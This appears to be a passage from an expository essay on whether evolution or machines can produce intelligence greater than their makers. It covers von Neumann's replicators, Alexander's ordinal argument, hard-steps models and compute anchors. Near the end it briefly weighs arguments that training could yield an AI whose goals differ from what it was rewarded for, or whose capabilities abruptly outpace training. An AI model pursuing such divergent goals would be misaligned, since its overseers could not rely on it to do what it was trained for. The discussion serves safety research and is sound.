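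Von Neumann's machine has a building unit, a copying unit, a unit that controls them, and a tape of instructions. The building unit reads the tape and builds whatever the tape describes. The copying unit then copies the tape without interpreting it and puts the copy in the new machine. If the tape describes the machine itself, the result is a working copy with its own tape. *From Idea to Reality* explains that using the tape both as instructions to follow and as something to copy avoids an infinite regress. Otherwise the tape would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a further description, and so on.

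Von Neumann showed that machines with this design could also have offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents could perform. Suppose the tape gains instructions for one extra device. The parent does not have the device, but its offspring will, and so will later generations, because each one copies the whole tape.

*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* formalizes the idea by assigning each system a "generation rank", which reflects its capacity to produce further systems that can reproduce. In most cases the rank falls strictly and irreversibly from parent to descendant, but systems above a certain threshold can escape the decline.

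Bacteria are above von Neumann's threshold but presumably far below Kelly's. They copy their own instructions, and some single-celled lineages eventually led to animals, but no bacterium can design anything. Von Neumann's result shows that making something need not involve a loss, but it doesn't show where a useful addition to the tape would come from. In living things, new instructions come from copying errors and other accidental changes, most of which do no good, and natural selection determines which ones last.

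### Is evolution an intelligence?

If natural selection is an intelligence, then human evolution is an example of a lesser intelligence creating a greater one, at least on a measure such as Kurzweil's. If natural selection is not an intelligence, human evolution instead supports the premise that greater intelligence can arise without an intelligence creating it.

In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) argues that intelligence can arise without an intelligent creator. He contrasts two theories of creation. In the older "trickle-down" theory, everything comes from something more exalted than itself, and ultimately from God. In Darwin's "bubble-up" theory, complex designs accumulate from simple beginnings. Robert MacKenzie, a Victorian critic of Darwin, thought the theory absurd because it implied that complete ignorance could produce a flawless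 machine. Dennett thinks this implication is exactly right.

He compares the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds in a stream with a lobster trap. Both have features that make good sense, such as openings of a suitable size. People who make lobster traps usually understand the reasons for these features and can explain them to others. Neither the larva nor anything else had to understand the reasons for the sieve's features, because larvae that happened to build better sieves left more offspring.

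In Dennett's account, Turing discovered something similar about calculation. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people who did sums for a living, many with degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do the same work perfectly by following simple rules, without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. He argues that as a system's competence grows, it becomes less and less plausible to say that it understands nothing. He doesn't think comprehension is a further ingredient that only a comprehending maker could supply, and he sees no reason why minds could not be made of parts that comprehend nothing, just as cells are made of parts that aren't alive.

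If Dennett is right, the maker of a mind does not need the understanding that the mind will have. Critics of AI such as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose reject his account of comprehension, and Dennett calls them "mind creationists" for it. The argument about capability does not depend on that dispute, because a machine could outperform its makers at designing other machines even if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

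Erden (2025) tentatively argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that evolution is itself intelligent. The argument relies on the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things stay ordered while their surroundings tend towards disorder. According to this principle, an organism behaves as though it had a model of its environment and were trying to avoid surprise. It does this by changing the model to fit what it observes, acting so that its observations fit the model, and looking for observations that will improve the model. Erden proposes that anything that does all three is intelligent in a reasonable sense, whether or not it is conscious.

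Erden then extends the argument from organisms to evolution. Each living thing keeps its own disorder low, so living things as a whole do too. Evolution governs living things as a whole, so the definition of intelligence might also apply to evolution. Erden calls the discussion speculative and lets the reader decide.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the parts to the whole. Every shopper in a market may plan carefully without the market having a plan. It is also hard to find anything in evolution that corresponds to looking for informative observations. An animal can explore a new valley to find out whether it has food, but mutations do not occur because they would test something useful. Erden's case is most persuasive on the point that evolution changes organisms to fit their environments, as a learner changes its beliefs to fit the evidence. Whether this alone counts as intelligence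 is largely a matter of definition. In the more usual sense of the word, which includes some ability to anticipate results, natural selection is not intelligent, and the history of life supports the claim that greater intelligence needs no intelligent maker.

### Alexander's argument

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives a mathematical version of the intuition about makers. He argues that a designer who fully understands its creation must be more intelligent than the creation. He quotes the logician Kurt Gödel's remark that a creator knows all the properties of its creatures, since they have only those it gave them.

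Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. They begin with 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. The smallest ordinal larger than all of these is ω, which is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then by ω · 2, ω² and much larger ordinals.

Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only programs that stand for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those ordinals. A program that prints only a program for 0 stands for 1. A program that runs forever, printing programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. An ordinal is computable if some program stands for it.

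Writing programs for larger and larger ordinals means repeatedly noticing a pattern and finding a way to jump past it. Alexander conjectures that each jump takes more intelligence than the one before. He therefore defines an agent's intelligence level as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which the agent knows a program.

The agents are highly idealised. Each one sits in an empty room for eternity and lists everything it can work out. It draws every logical consequence of what it knows, it never believes anything false, and a computer could print the whole list. Suppose that A designs B, and that A knows both B's code and the fact that B is truthful. Alexander calls this total endorsement. The argument then goes as follows:

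1. A can use B's code to find a program, P, that prints exactly those programs that B knows to stand for ordinals.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything P prints really does stand for an ordinal.
3. By the rule for programs and ordinals, A can conclude that P stands for an ordinal too.
4. That ordinal is the smallest one larger than all those B knows, which is B's intelligence level by definition.
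5. A's level must be larger than any ordinal for which A knows a program. So A's level is higher than B's.

Suppose B knows programs for all the finite numbers and nothing beyond them, so B's level is ω. A knows a program that prints all of B's programs. That program stands for ω, so A's level is at least ω + 1.

A sequence of ordinals can't keep going down forever. If A totally endorses B, B totally endorses C, and so on, each agent has a lower level than its maker, so the chain must end. Alexander points out that this result matters even to people who don't accept ordinals as a measure of intelligence, because it rules out an endless chain of designers each of whom fully understands and trusts the next. But there is no fixed limit on how many steps can follow an agent at level ω, because the next agent could be at level one million or any other finite level.

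Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, and he describes an exception to his own argument. Two designers could each write half of a new machine's code and keep that half secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the proof would not apply to either, and the machine could outrank both.

Natural selection doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, because it is a process with no knowledge of anything, including the code of the organisms it produces and whether their beliefs are true. It also has no general tendency to produce agents that believe only truths. For example, an animal that often mistakes a shadow for a predator may live longer than one that is usually right but occasionally fails to run from a real one.

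For trained neural networks, the conditions hold only in part. Developers have all of a network's parameters and can run it whenever they like, so in one sense they know its code. But they don't know that it is truthful. Language models sometimes produce false statements, including mathematical ones. Even if a model never did, its developers would have to know this, and they couldn't learn it just by reading the parameters. Erden describes the inner workings of such networks as totally incomprehensible, but the argument doesn't need a claim that strong. The proof fails as long as the developers cannot establish that everything the network treats as true is true.

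The theorem also implies that if a machine reaches at least its maker's level on this scale, the maker cannot know both the machine's code and that the machine is truthful. A designer who wants to create something greater, in Alexander's sense, has to give up at least one of these kinds of knowledge.

The argument's greatest limitation is that it ignores time. An agent with unlimited time can work through any program by hand. Deep Blue's programmers could have followed its code and made the same moves, given enough time and paper, so by this standard they already had its ability at chess. Suppose a mathematician writes a program that searches for proofs from axioms she trusts. An idealised version of her could totally endorse the program and would outrank it, yet the program might find proofs in an hour that the real mathematician would not find in her lifetime. Kurzweil's measure depends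 almost entirely on time, so it ranks evolution's products far above evolution itself. Alexander's leaves time out, so it can rank a program below a person whom the program regularly outperforms.

Alexander considers the possibility that B, once built, learns from the world. He answers that someone could tell A everything B has observed and then compare the two again. But this would give A the information that might have put B ahead, so it doesn't show that B wasn't ahead before A received it.

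### Where the added capability comes from

Natural selection and machine learning both try out variations and keep the ones that do better in some test. The test results supply information that the maker did not have. The intuition about makers leaves out this source because it is based on the assumption that everything in the product comes from the maker.

A simple rule for predicting coin tosses shows how this works. Yudkowsky uses it to explain how a learner can be general. Suppose a coin may be biased to any degree, and each degree of bias is equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

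(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before the first toss, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. Whether the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time or 7 per cent, the rule's estimate will get close to that figure within a few hundred tosses. Whoever wrote the rule need not have known anything about this coin, because the tosses supply the information.

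Laplace's rule can learn only what its design allows. If heads and tails alternate, a person soon notices the pattern, but the rule keeps giving heads a probability of about one half. A learner also needs an environment with some regularity. If every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, past tosses would not help anyone predict the next one. Both evolution and machine learning depend on the world being more regular than that.

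Natural selection gathers information in a mathematically similar way. Erden cites work that establishes a formal equivalence between the equations for selection and Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. In the simplest case, where organisms copy themselves exactly, the two rules are:

new share of a variant = old share × its fitness / average fitness

new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × how well it predicted the evidence / average for all hypotheses

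A variant's share of the population corresponds to a degree of belief, and its success in reproducing corresponds to successful prediction. Suppose 1 per cent of a population carries a variant that leaves 10 per cent more offspring than the alternative. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a tenth in each generation, so after 49 generations most of the population carries a variant that reflects a fact about the environment. Selection of this kind can only change how common existing variants are, and mutation has to supply new ones.

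In *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), Kurzweil argues that variation alone adds nothing useful. His example is cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They can generate intricate and apparently random patterns, but in his view running them longer does not make them more complex in any interesting sense. That requires evolution, he says, which a very short program can simulate to produce something much more complex than itself. He thinks brains develop in a comparable way. In his account, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so much of the wiring starts out partly random and becomes meaningful as the brain learns from its environment.

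The training of neural networks has the same two ingredients. A network begins with random weights, which Erden compares to a large initial stock of variation. Gradient descent then strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others. One important difference from natural selection is that the network gets no regular supply of new mutations. But in both processes, the information that makes the result useful comes largely from outside, with networks getting it from training data and organisms from their environment.

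People used tests to exceed their own abilities long before they had computers. Dennett gives the example of the straightedge. You need a straightedge to draw a straight line, and it helps to have one when making another. There had to be a first straightedge, but later ones could be better because toolmakers have repeatedly used less accurate tools to make more accurate ones. One classic method for making flat surfaces uses three metal plates. Two plates ground together may end up as a matching hollow and bulge, so the method grinds three against one another in alternating pairs. Every pair can fit together only if all three plates are flat. The plates don't have to start flat, because the accuracy comes from testing whether every pair fits.

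A test does not always have to bring in facts about the outside world. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the game determine which moves are best, but nobody can work through all the possibilities. The programmers supplied the rules, and the program gradually found some of their consequences by playing millions of practice games. Its makers lacked the time to work these out, whereas the makers in the coin example lacked a fact. A machine may exceed its makers by overcoming either limit. More computing can make up for a lack of time, but it cannot reveal the bias of a coin that nobody has tossed.

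### Exceeding a maker in one domain

Game-playing programs are the clearest cases of people making something better than themselves at a task that seemed to require intelligence. Deep Blue played better chess than its programmers and the masters who advised them, but it relied on chess knowledge that people had given it. The original AlphaGo also started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and surpassed human players after three days of practice. Yudkowsky notes that even the most talented person, reinventing Go alone, could not expect to beat a professional of the lowest rank.

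He saw no reason why the same could not happen with reasoning or scientific research. He pointed out that human civilisation also had to learn science with no outside teacher. He ranked learners roughly by generality, starting with a rule that always predicts heads with the same probability, followed by Laplace's rule, human beings, and an ideal learner that could find any pattern a short program can produce. Each can cope with a wider range of environments than the one before, and he found no sharp break between a learner that masters Go and one that masters science.

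Even without a sharp break, the same method may not work equally well all along the scale. Go has fixed rules, a program can play a complete game in seconds, and the winner is always clear, whereas a new drug may need years of trials before anyone knows whether it works. Yudkowsky is right that a learner can need some experience without needing a great deal, but how much it needs and how quickly it can get that experience still vary by subject.

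Mathematics is closer to Go than to medicine in this respect. If a proof is written in a formal language, a simple program can check every step. Neither the program nor the person who wrote it needs to be able to find the proof. A system can therefore try a vast number of arguments and learn from the ones that pass, without a mathematician marking each attempt. However, the program can confirm only that a proof is valid, not that the theorem was worth proving.

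A machine can exceed its maker in one domain without exceeding it in general. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation, and a calculator that beats everyone at arithmetic is not more intelligent than its manufacturer. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass humans at every intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses them in many domains but not all does not meet his definition. His argument for an intelligence explosion requires less. Designing AI systems is the activity that drives the explosion, so a machine that surpassed its makers at that could begin the process even if it remained worse than them at other things.

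## Does evolution show that building intelligence is within human reach?

Even if a lesser process can produce a greater intelligence, people may not be able to do the same with the time and computers they have. Several writers think evolution gives reason for optimism here too, because it produced human brains without foresight, and engineers who can plan ahead should be able to build something comparable.

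The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI with flight. Long before people flew, birds, bats and insects were proof that heavy bodies could fly, and aircraft far surpassed these animals within a few decades of the first successes. Moravec also argued that if a device is too difficult for our technology to design, we should not expect to find it in nature, so whatever has evolved cannot be impossibly hard to design.

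Moravec's reason is that engineers and evolution both have to work in stages, because there are too many possible designs to search all at once. Suppose a device has 30 parts and each can take two forms. There are about a billion possible designs. If a designer can settle the parts in six groups of five, testing each group separately, there are only 6 × 32 = 192 combinations to try. Moravec argued that evolution worked in stages by building proteins from amino acids, cells from proteins and animals from cells. This shortens the search only if each stage can be tested separately. For natural selection, that means each stage must already help its carriers to reproduce.

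The principle establishes little about speed, because a task can be possible and still take a billion years. Moravec relied on flight to support the claim that people could build intelligence about as quickly as they had achieved other technologies. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a character called Shorty forecasts powered flight from the date at which engines would match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. An objector replies that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so engineers might need a similarly long search. The historical data support Shorty's forecast. But flight is only one case, and people discuss it because it succeeded. Evolution also produced living cells, and nobody has yet built one from simple chemicals.

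### The premises

Chalmers refined his two-premise version of the argument to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". With this wording, a sceptic who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck rejects the premise about what evolution did, instead of the premise about what engineers can do.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide the argument into smaller steps:

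1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If evolution could do this without great difficulty, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine as intelligent as a human.
4. If the task is within engineers' abilities in this sense, they will probably complete it before long.
5. So engineers will probably produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

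Premise 3 requires some confidence in engineers, which must be justified by something other than evolution. That confidence can also make the argument from evolution redundant, because engineers who can solve problems that defeat blind search may succeed however hard intelligence was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4, but it too is a judgement about technological progress. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest largely on such beliefs about history and technological change, which technical expertise alone cannot settle.

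Another version of the argument is based on computing power instead of engineers' ingenuity. According to this version, computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the relevant parts of evolution on a human timescale by varying and selecting programs. Both versions depend on premise 2.

### Why success on Earth is weak evidence

Premise 2 is not a safe inference from premise 1. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. Because of the observation selection effect, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it, whichever possibility is true.

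To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the universe contains 10^15 suitable planets and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Under the first, Common, intelligence evolves on 1 planet in 10, or about 10^14 planets. Under the second, Rare, it evolves on 1 in 10^12, or about 1,000 planets. How should the inhabitants of one of the planets with intelligent life update their beliefs about the two hypotheses?

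They might treat their planet as a random draw from all suitable planets. The chance that a random planet has intelligent life is 0.1 on Common and 10^-12 on Rare, so the odds become 10^11 to 1 in favour of Common. In slides on the same problem, Shulman calls treating Earth as typical of planets the naive view. It ignores that nobody is around to make the inference on planets where intelligence did not evolve.

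The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) uses a random observer instead of a random planet. Under SSA, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class. If that class is "intelligent beings that evolved", then every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Observing that intelligence evolved on one's own planet is therefore certain under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

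The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, weighting each by the number of observers who would be in your situation. If each civilisation has about the same population, Common has 10^11 times as many such observers, so the odds return to 10^11 to 1.

| Rule | Odds of Common to Rare |
|---|---|
| Earth is a random planet | 10^11 to 1 |
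| SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the class | 1 to 1 |
| SSA combined with SIA | 10^11 to 1 |

The even odds under SSA depend on the universe being large. With only 10^10 suitable planets, the chance that intelligence evolved anywhere would be about 1 per cent under Rare, so the existence of any observers would favour Common by about 100 to 1. In a big enough universe, observers exist under either hypothesis, so their existence favours neither.

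SIA saves premise 2, but many people object that it leads to extreme confidence from very little evidence. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 1 in 10^1000, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable. SIA also implies that anyone who gives some chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it.

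SIA does not simply favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence either. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually arose much sooner, there would be more civilisations but perhaps fewer that arose on a planet as old as ours. Humans also see no sign of aliens, who might have settled the Earth first if they were common. Taken alone, these observations push an SIA user towards thinking that evolving intelligence is of intermediate difficulty, or that something stops civilisations from spreading. Shulman and Bostrom find that SIA still gives negligible probability to its being extremely hard.

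The choice between the rules remains unsettled. Readers who don't want to rely on SIA need evidence that their own existence did not guarantee. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers. Humans don't descend from bats and didn't need echolocation to exist, so finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the higher figure over the lower one by 100, even under SSA.

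### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Animal intelligence outside the human line is evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The human line separated from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

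Moravec relied heavily on such cases. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It probes the bowl and returns to its den several times, then grips the bowl and the cork with its tentacles and pulls. He also noted that birds perform some advanced kinds of learning with forebrain regions that, according to 1970s anatomy, had no counterpart in mammals. A film is weak evidence of what octopuses can generally do, but later research on octopuses and crows supports the wider point that complex learning evolved more than once.

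These animals make it less likely that evolution needed enormous luck to get from a simple nervous system to the abilities of a crow. That removes some of the ways human intelligence could have been hard to evolve, and so lowers the probability that it was. In his slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and that of a human, or the luck may have come earlier, in an ancestor whose brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

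A lucky event early in evolution would be hard to detect. Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and their development relies on some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in a common ancestor. Similarly, octopuses and humans may both have benefited from some obscure feature of the neurons of their wormlike common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. If so, the origin of nervous systems could itself have been very improbable. A separate origin of neurons in comb jellies would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

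A late hard step is also difficult to exclude, because no other living species has human-level intelligence, and one might expect a second case if the step from crow to human were easy. However, humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool user, which may prevent other species from following. The evidence from crows could also mislead because their brains may work by methods that, like those of chess programs, do not extend to the full range of human abilities.

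### Carter's hard steps

The timing of major changes in the fossil record provides further evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Nobody knew how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers. If the average were far less than 10 billion years, people should expect to find themselves on a much younger Earth. If it were about 10 billion, it would match the life of a star only by coincidence, since the two are unrelated. Carter preferred to think that the average is far longer. Most planets would then run out of time, and the few that produced observers would tend to do so fairly late.

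He attributed this to "hard steps", essential changes that would each usually take longer than the time available. Suppose a step has a small constant chance λ of happening in any year. The chance that it happens within t years is about λt, as long as that is small. The chance that n hard steps all happen in order within t years is about

λ₁λ₂ … λₙ tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets that finish before their habitable period T ends. The fraction of them that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, because the λs and the n! cancel. On average they finish at

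n / (n + 1) × T,

and the average gap between steps, like the average time left after the last one, is T/(n + 1).

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the cancellation with the economist Robin Hanson's example of a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among people who succeed, the two easy locks still take about their usual time, but the other three all take similar times, typically 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Replacing one of those three with a lock that normally takes a million years would barely change these times. The timing of evolutionary steps can therefore help estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was.

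If the Earth is habitable for 10 billion years and humans arrived after 5 billion, the formula gives n = 1. Later climate models suggest that the warming Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, which shortens the habitable period to 6 billion years and gives n = 5. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore raised his original estimate from one or two hard steps to between four and eight. He thought five steps fitted the fossil record best if life began on Earth, or six if it began on Mars.

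Carter's model implies that intelligent life is rare, which counts against the most optimistic reading of evolution, but the model also counts against some pessimistic readings. If the Earth had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when humans appeared, and intelligence took seven hard steps, only about a fifth of the planets where intelligence evolves would produce it as early as ours did. For twenty steps the formula gives about 1 per cent, and for a hundred, less than one in a billion. The timing therefore fits poorly with the idea that evolution got through hundreds of improbable steps by luck. Evolution is also very unlikely to have completed two hard steps in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, though it could have completed one.

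How much evolution's hard steps matter for AI depends on which steps they were. An engineer can run a computer on mains electricity and doesn't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell nucleus. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Carter's original candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If only the genetic code was hard, it should be little obstacle to AI developers, but they may face the same problem evolution did if the last change in the brain was hard. The timing doesn't show how improbable that change was.

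The model can also miss difficulty that causes no delay. Suppose nervous systems arise quickly on most planets, but only a few designs can develop into human-level brains, and whichever design appears first takes over. Most planets would never produce human-level brains, but where such brains did evolve, they would take no longer than if they were easy to evolve.

### Were the steps hard at all?

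Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, dispute the assumptions behind Carter's model. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with nuclei, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. By their dating, the gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, and the longest are only two or three times the shortest. They acknowledge that this fits the model well. But the steps are thought to be improbable mostly because each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that.

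A lineage may have made the same change and then died out. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from a bacterium that another cell absorbed over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had acquired photosynthetic structures in much the same way, from a different bacterium, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know about this second case.

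The first lineage to evolve a trait may also prevent others from evolving it. Early photosynthetic bacteria may have outcompeted later rivals before they could evolve the same chemistry. Humans may likewise have outcompeted their rivals, though researchers still debate whether humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Some changes also destroy the conditions that made them possible. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which would prevent life from starting again in the same way. Mills and colleagues add that tool use, problem-solving and the other components of human intelligence all have precursors in other animals. This makes it less likely that human intelligence came from a single breakthrough, but a difference of degree can still be very hard to evolve.

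Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared so late because the Earth's environment was unsuitable earlier. Large animals need plenty of oxygen, for example, which the atmosphere lacked for most of its history. On their account, each evolutionary change leading to humans became likely once the environment allowed it, so the timing depended on how long geological processes took to create the right conditions.

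Carter had considered the oxygen explanation in 2007. If suitable conditions began less than a billion years ago and will last about another billion, the habitable period is much shorter and the number of hard steps falls back to one or two. He thought it more plausible that the rise in oxygen was itself the product of a hard biological step, perhaps the evolution of sex, which sped up evolution and led to forms of life whose remains buried more carbon. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether oxygen rose through a slow but predictable process or a lucky biological change. Mills and colleagues say their alternative is testable and do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. If they are right, premise 2 is much better supported, since even the arrival of humans or something like them may have been probable.

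### Evolution as a quantity of computing

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's search for intelligence, supposing that intelligence was not hard to evolve. They count neurons, because testing a candidate brain means running it. There are about 10^19 insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total, and allowing for other animals raises this to 10^25. A computer would then have to simulate 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finish within one year.

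The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and the most detailed take billions. Models that treat groups of neurons together could reduce this to between 1 and 10 per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom give a total of between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. Their inputs yield the upper figure, but the lower one should be about 10^34 (10^25 neurons, at one operation per second each, running a billion times faster than real time). The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Hardware was improving tenfold every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would add only about 15 orders of magnitude.

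A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a figure close to the bottom of this range, about 10^41, as her "evolution anchor". It was one of six biological quantities she used to estimate how much computing it might take to train a transformative AI system. The anchor is appealing because evolution has already produced intelligence at least once, so developers with 10^41 operations could imitate it if other methods failed.

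That makes the anchor look like an upper limit, but only under certain assumptions. It includes the computation done by nervous systems but not the computing needed to simulate their environment, which evolution didn't have to simulate. A physically exact simulation would take far more computing, although a simpler environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. The anchor also assumes that Earth's history was a typical search. If intelligence evolves on only 1 suitable planet in 10^12, reliably repeating evolution's success could take 10^12 searches of that size, or 10^53 operations.

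Other considerations make 10^41 look far too high. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it often worked against intelligence because brains use energy. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might lower the figure by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing between them.

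A more basic objection to using biology to set computing targets dates from the 1970s. In 1976, Moravec estimated that matching the human visual system would take about 1.6 million of the computers that AI researchers then commonly used, and thought the gap could close in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose initials are in the file name, doubted that existing ideas would be adequate even with a billion times as much processing power. The author also thought that the computers of the day might reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. On this view, an estimate of the computing power needed is of little use without a method. The evolution anchor partly answers the objection by including the computing needed to search for a method, but it doesn't estimate how much computing a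 better search could save.

AI developers have since found methods that use far less. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained its Grok 4 model, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations, among the largest published estimates for any model. Developers rarely disclose such figures, and newer models may have used considerably more. The evolution anchor is larger than the Grok 4 estimate by a factor of

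10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14.

A model trained with a hundred times as much computing as Grok 4 would still fall short of the anchor by a factor of two trillion.

Systems trained on this scale write working software, hold conversations on almost any subject and solve mathematical problems that defeat most people. People dispute how close this comes to general human-level intelligence. But these abilities would not exist yet if producing them had required anything like 10^41 operations. So the anchor may still be a valid upper limit, but it is a poor estimate of how much computation engineers need. These systems are now more direct evidence than evolution that people can build machines with broad intellectual abilities.

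The factor of 2 × 10^14 does not measure how much better engineers are at searching than evolution. The figure for evolution includes every animal that failed, while the figure for Grok 4 covers one model and leaves out the years of experiments that led to it. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which was not available to evolution and exists only because evolution produced human brains.

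## What in AI development corresponds to evolution?

Anyone who bases an AI forecast on evolution has to specify which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Natural selection could correspond to the engineers, gradient descent, the choice of a network's design, or an AI system that builds its successor. These mappings lead to different forecasts, and people who disagree about the analogy sometimes have different mappings in mind.

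### Four mappings

| Mapping | What fits | What fails | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers are evolution, and the AI is the brain | A slow designer builds a faster one | Engineers have foresight and can study what they build | AI will overtake human designers, as humans overtook natural selection |
| Gradient descent is evolution, and the trained model is the human | An automatic search produces abilities that nobody wrote by hand | Gradient descent sets a network's connections directly, while selection changes a short genome that has to grow a brain | What a model learns while running may suddenly outpace what training can add |
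| Choosing the architecture is evolution, and training is lifetime learning | Short instructions set up a learner, which gets most of its knowledge from data | People write the instructions, and developers can copy a trained network | Progress will depend on better learning algorithms, data and hardware |
| An AI system is the maker of its successor | Each version inherits most of its design and passes on its changes | No animal designs its offspring, so biology has no example | Progress will accelerate if each gain makes the next one easier |

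Vinge's comparison treats engineers as evolution, although engineers, unlike natural selection, can already test ideas in their heads.

Treating gradient descent as evolution leads to the most dramatic forecast, that a model's capabilities might explode within a small fraction of its training time. Quintin Pope summarises and rejects the argument for this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The argument is that evolution built brains, whose learning then produced new capabilities much faster than evolution could. Training might likewise build something inside a model that gains abilities faster than gradient descent can add them. Pope objects that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Paul Christiano has suggested one such cause, that selection favoured intelligence only weakly until recently.

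Arguments about goals use the same mapping. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, but most people do not make that their main aim, so by analogy an AI may not want what its training rewarded. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. The argument can be restated without attributing goals to evolution, as the claim that a process that favours one thing can produce minds that want another. But human evolution is only one example, so it does not show how often this happens or whether gradient descent would do it as readily as natural selection did.

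If choosing the architecture is evolution and training is lifetime learning, then training is the fast inner process, and this mapping gives no reason to expect a still faster one inside the trained model. By contrast, the mapping in which an AI makes its successor is close to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Laboratories already use AI for part of their research, but evolution cannot be used to predict how far this will go, because no animal has ever reasoned about how to improve its offspring's brain.

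### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against treating gradient descent as evolution. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and reason about new subjects much as people do. Byrnes expects automated search to help build one, but he doubts that development will meet all three of these conditions:

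- People run an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so the programmers do not know how the inner algorithm works.
- The inner algorithm is the general intelligence and can work without the outer one.

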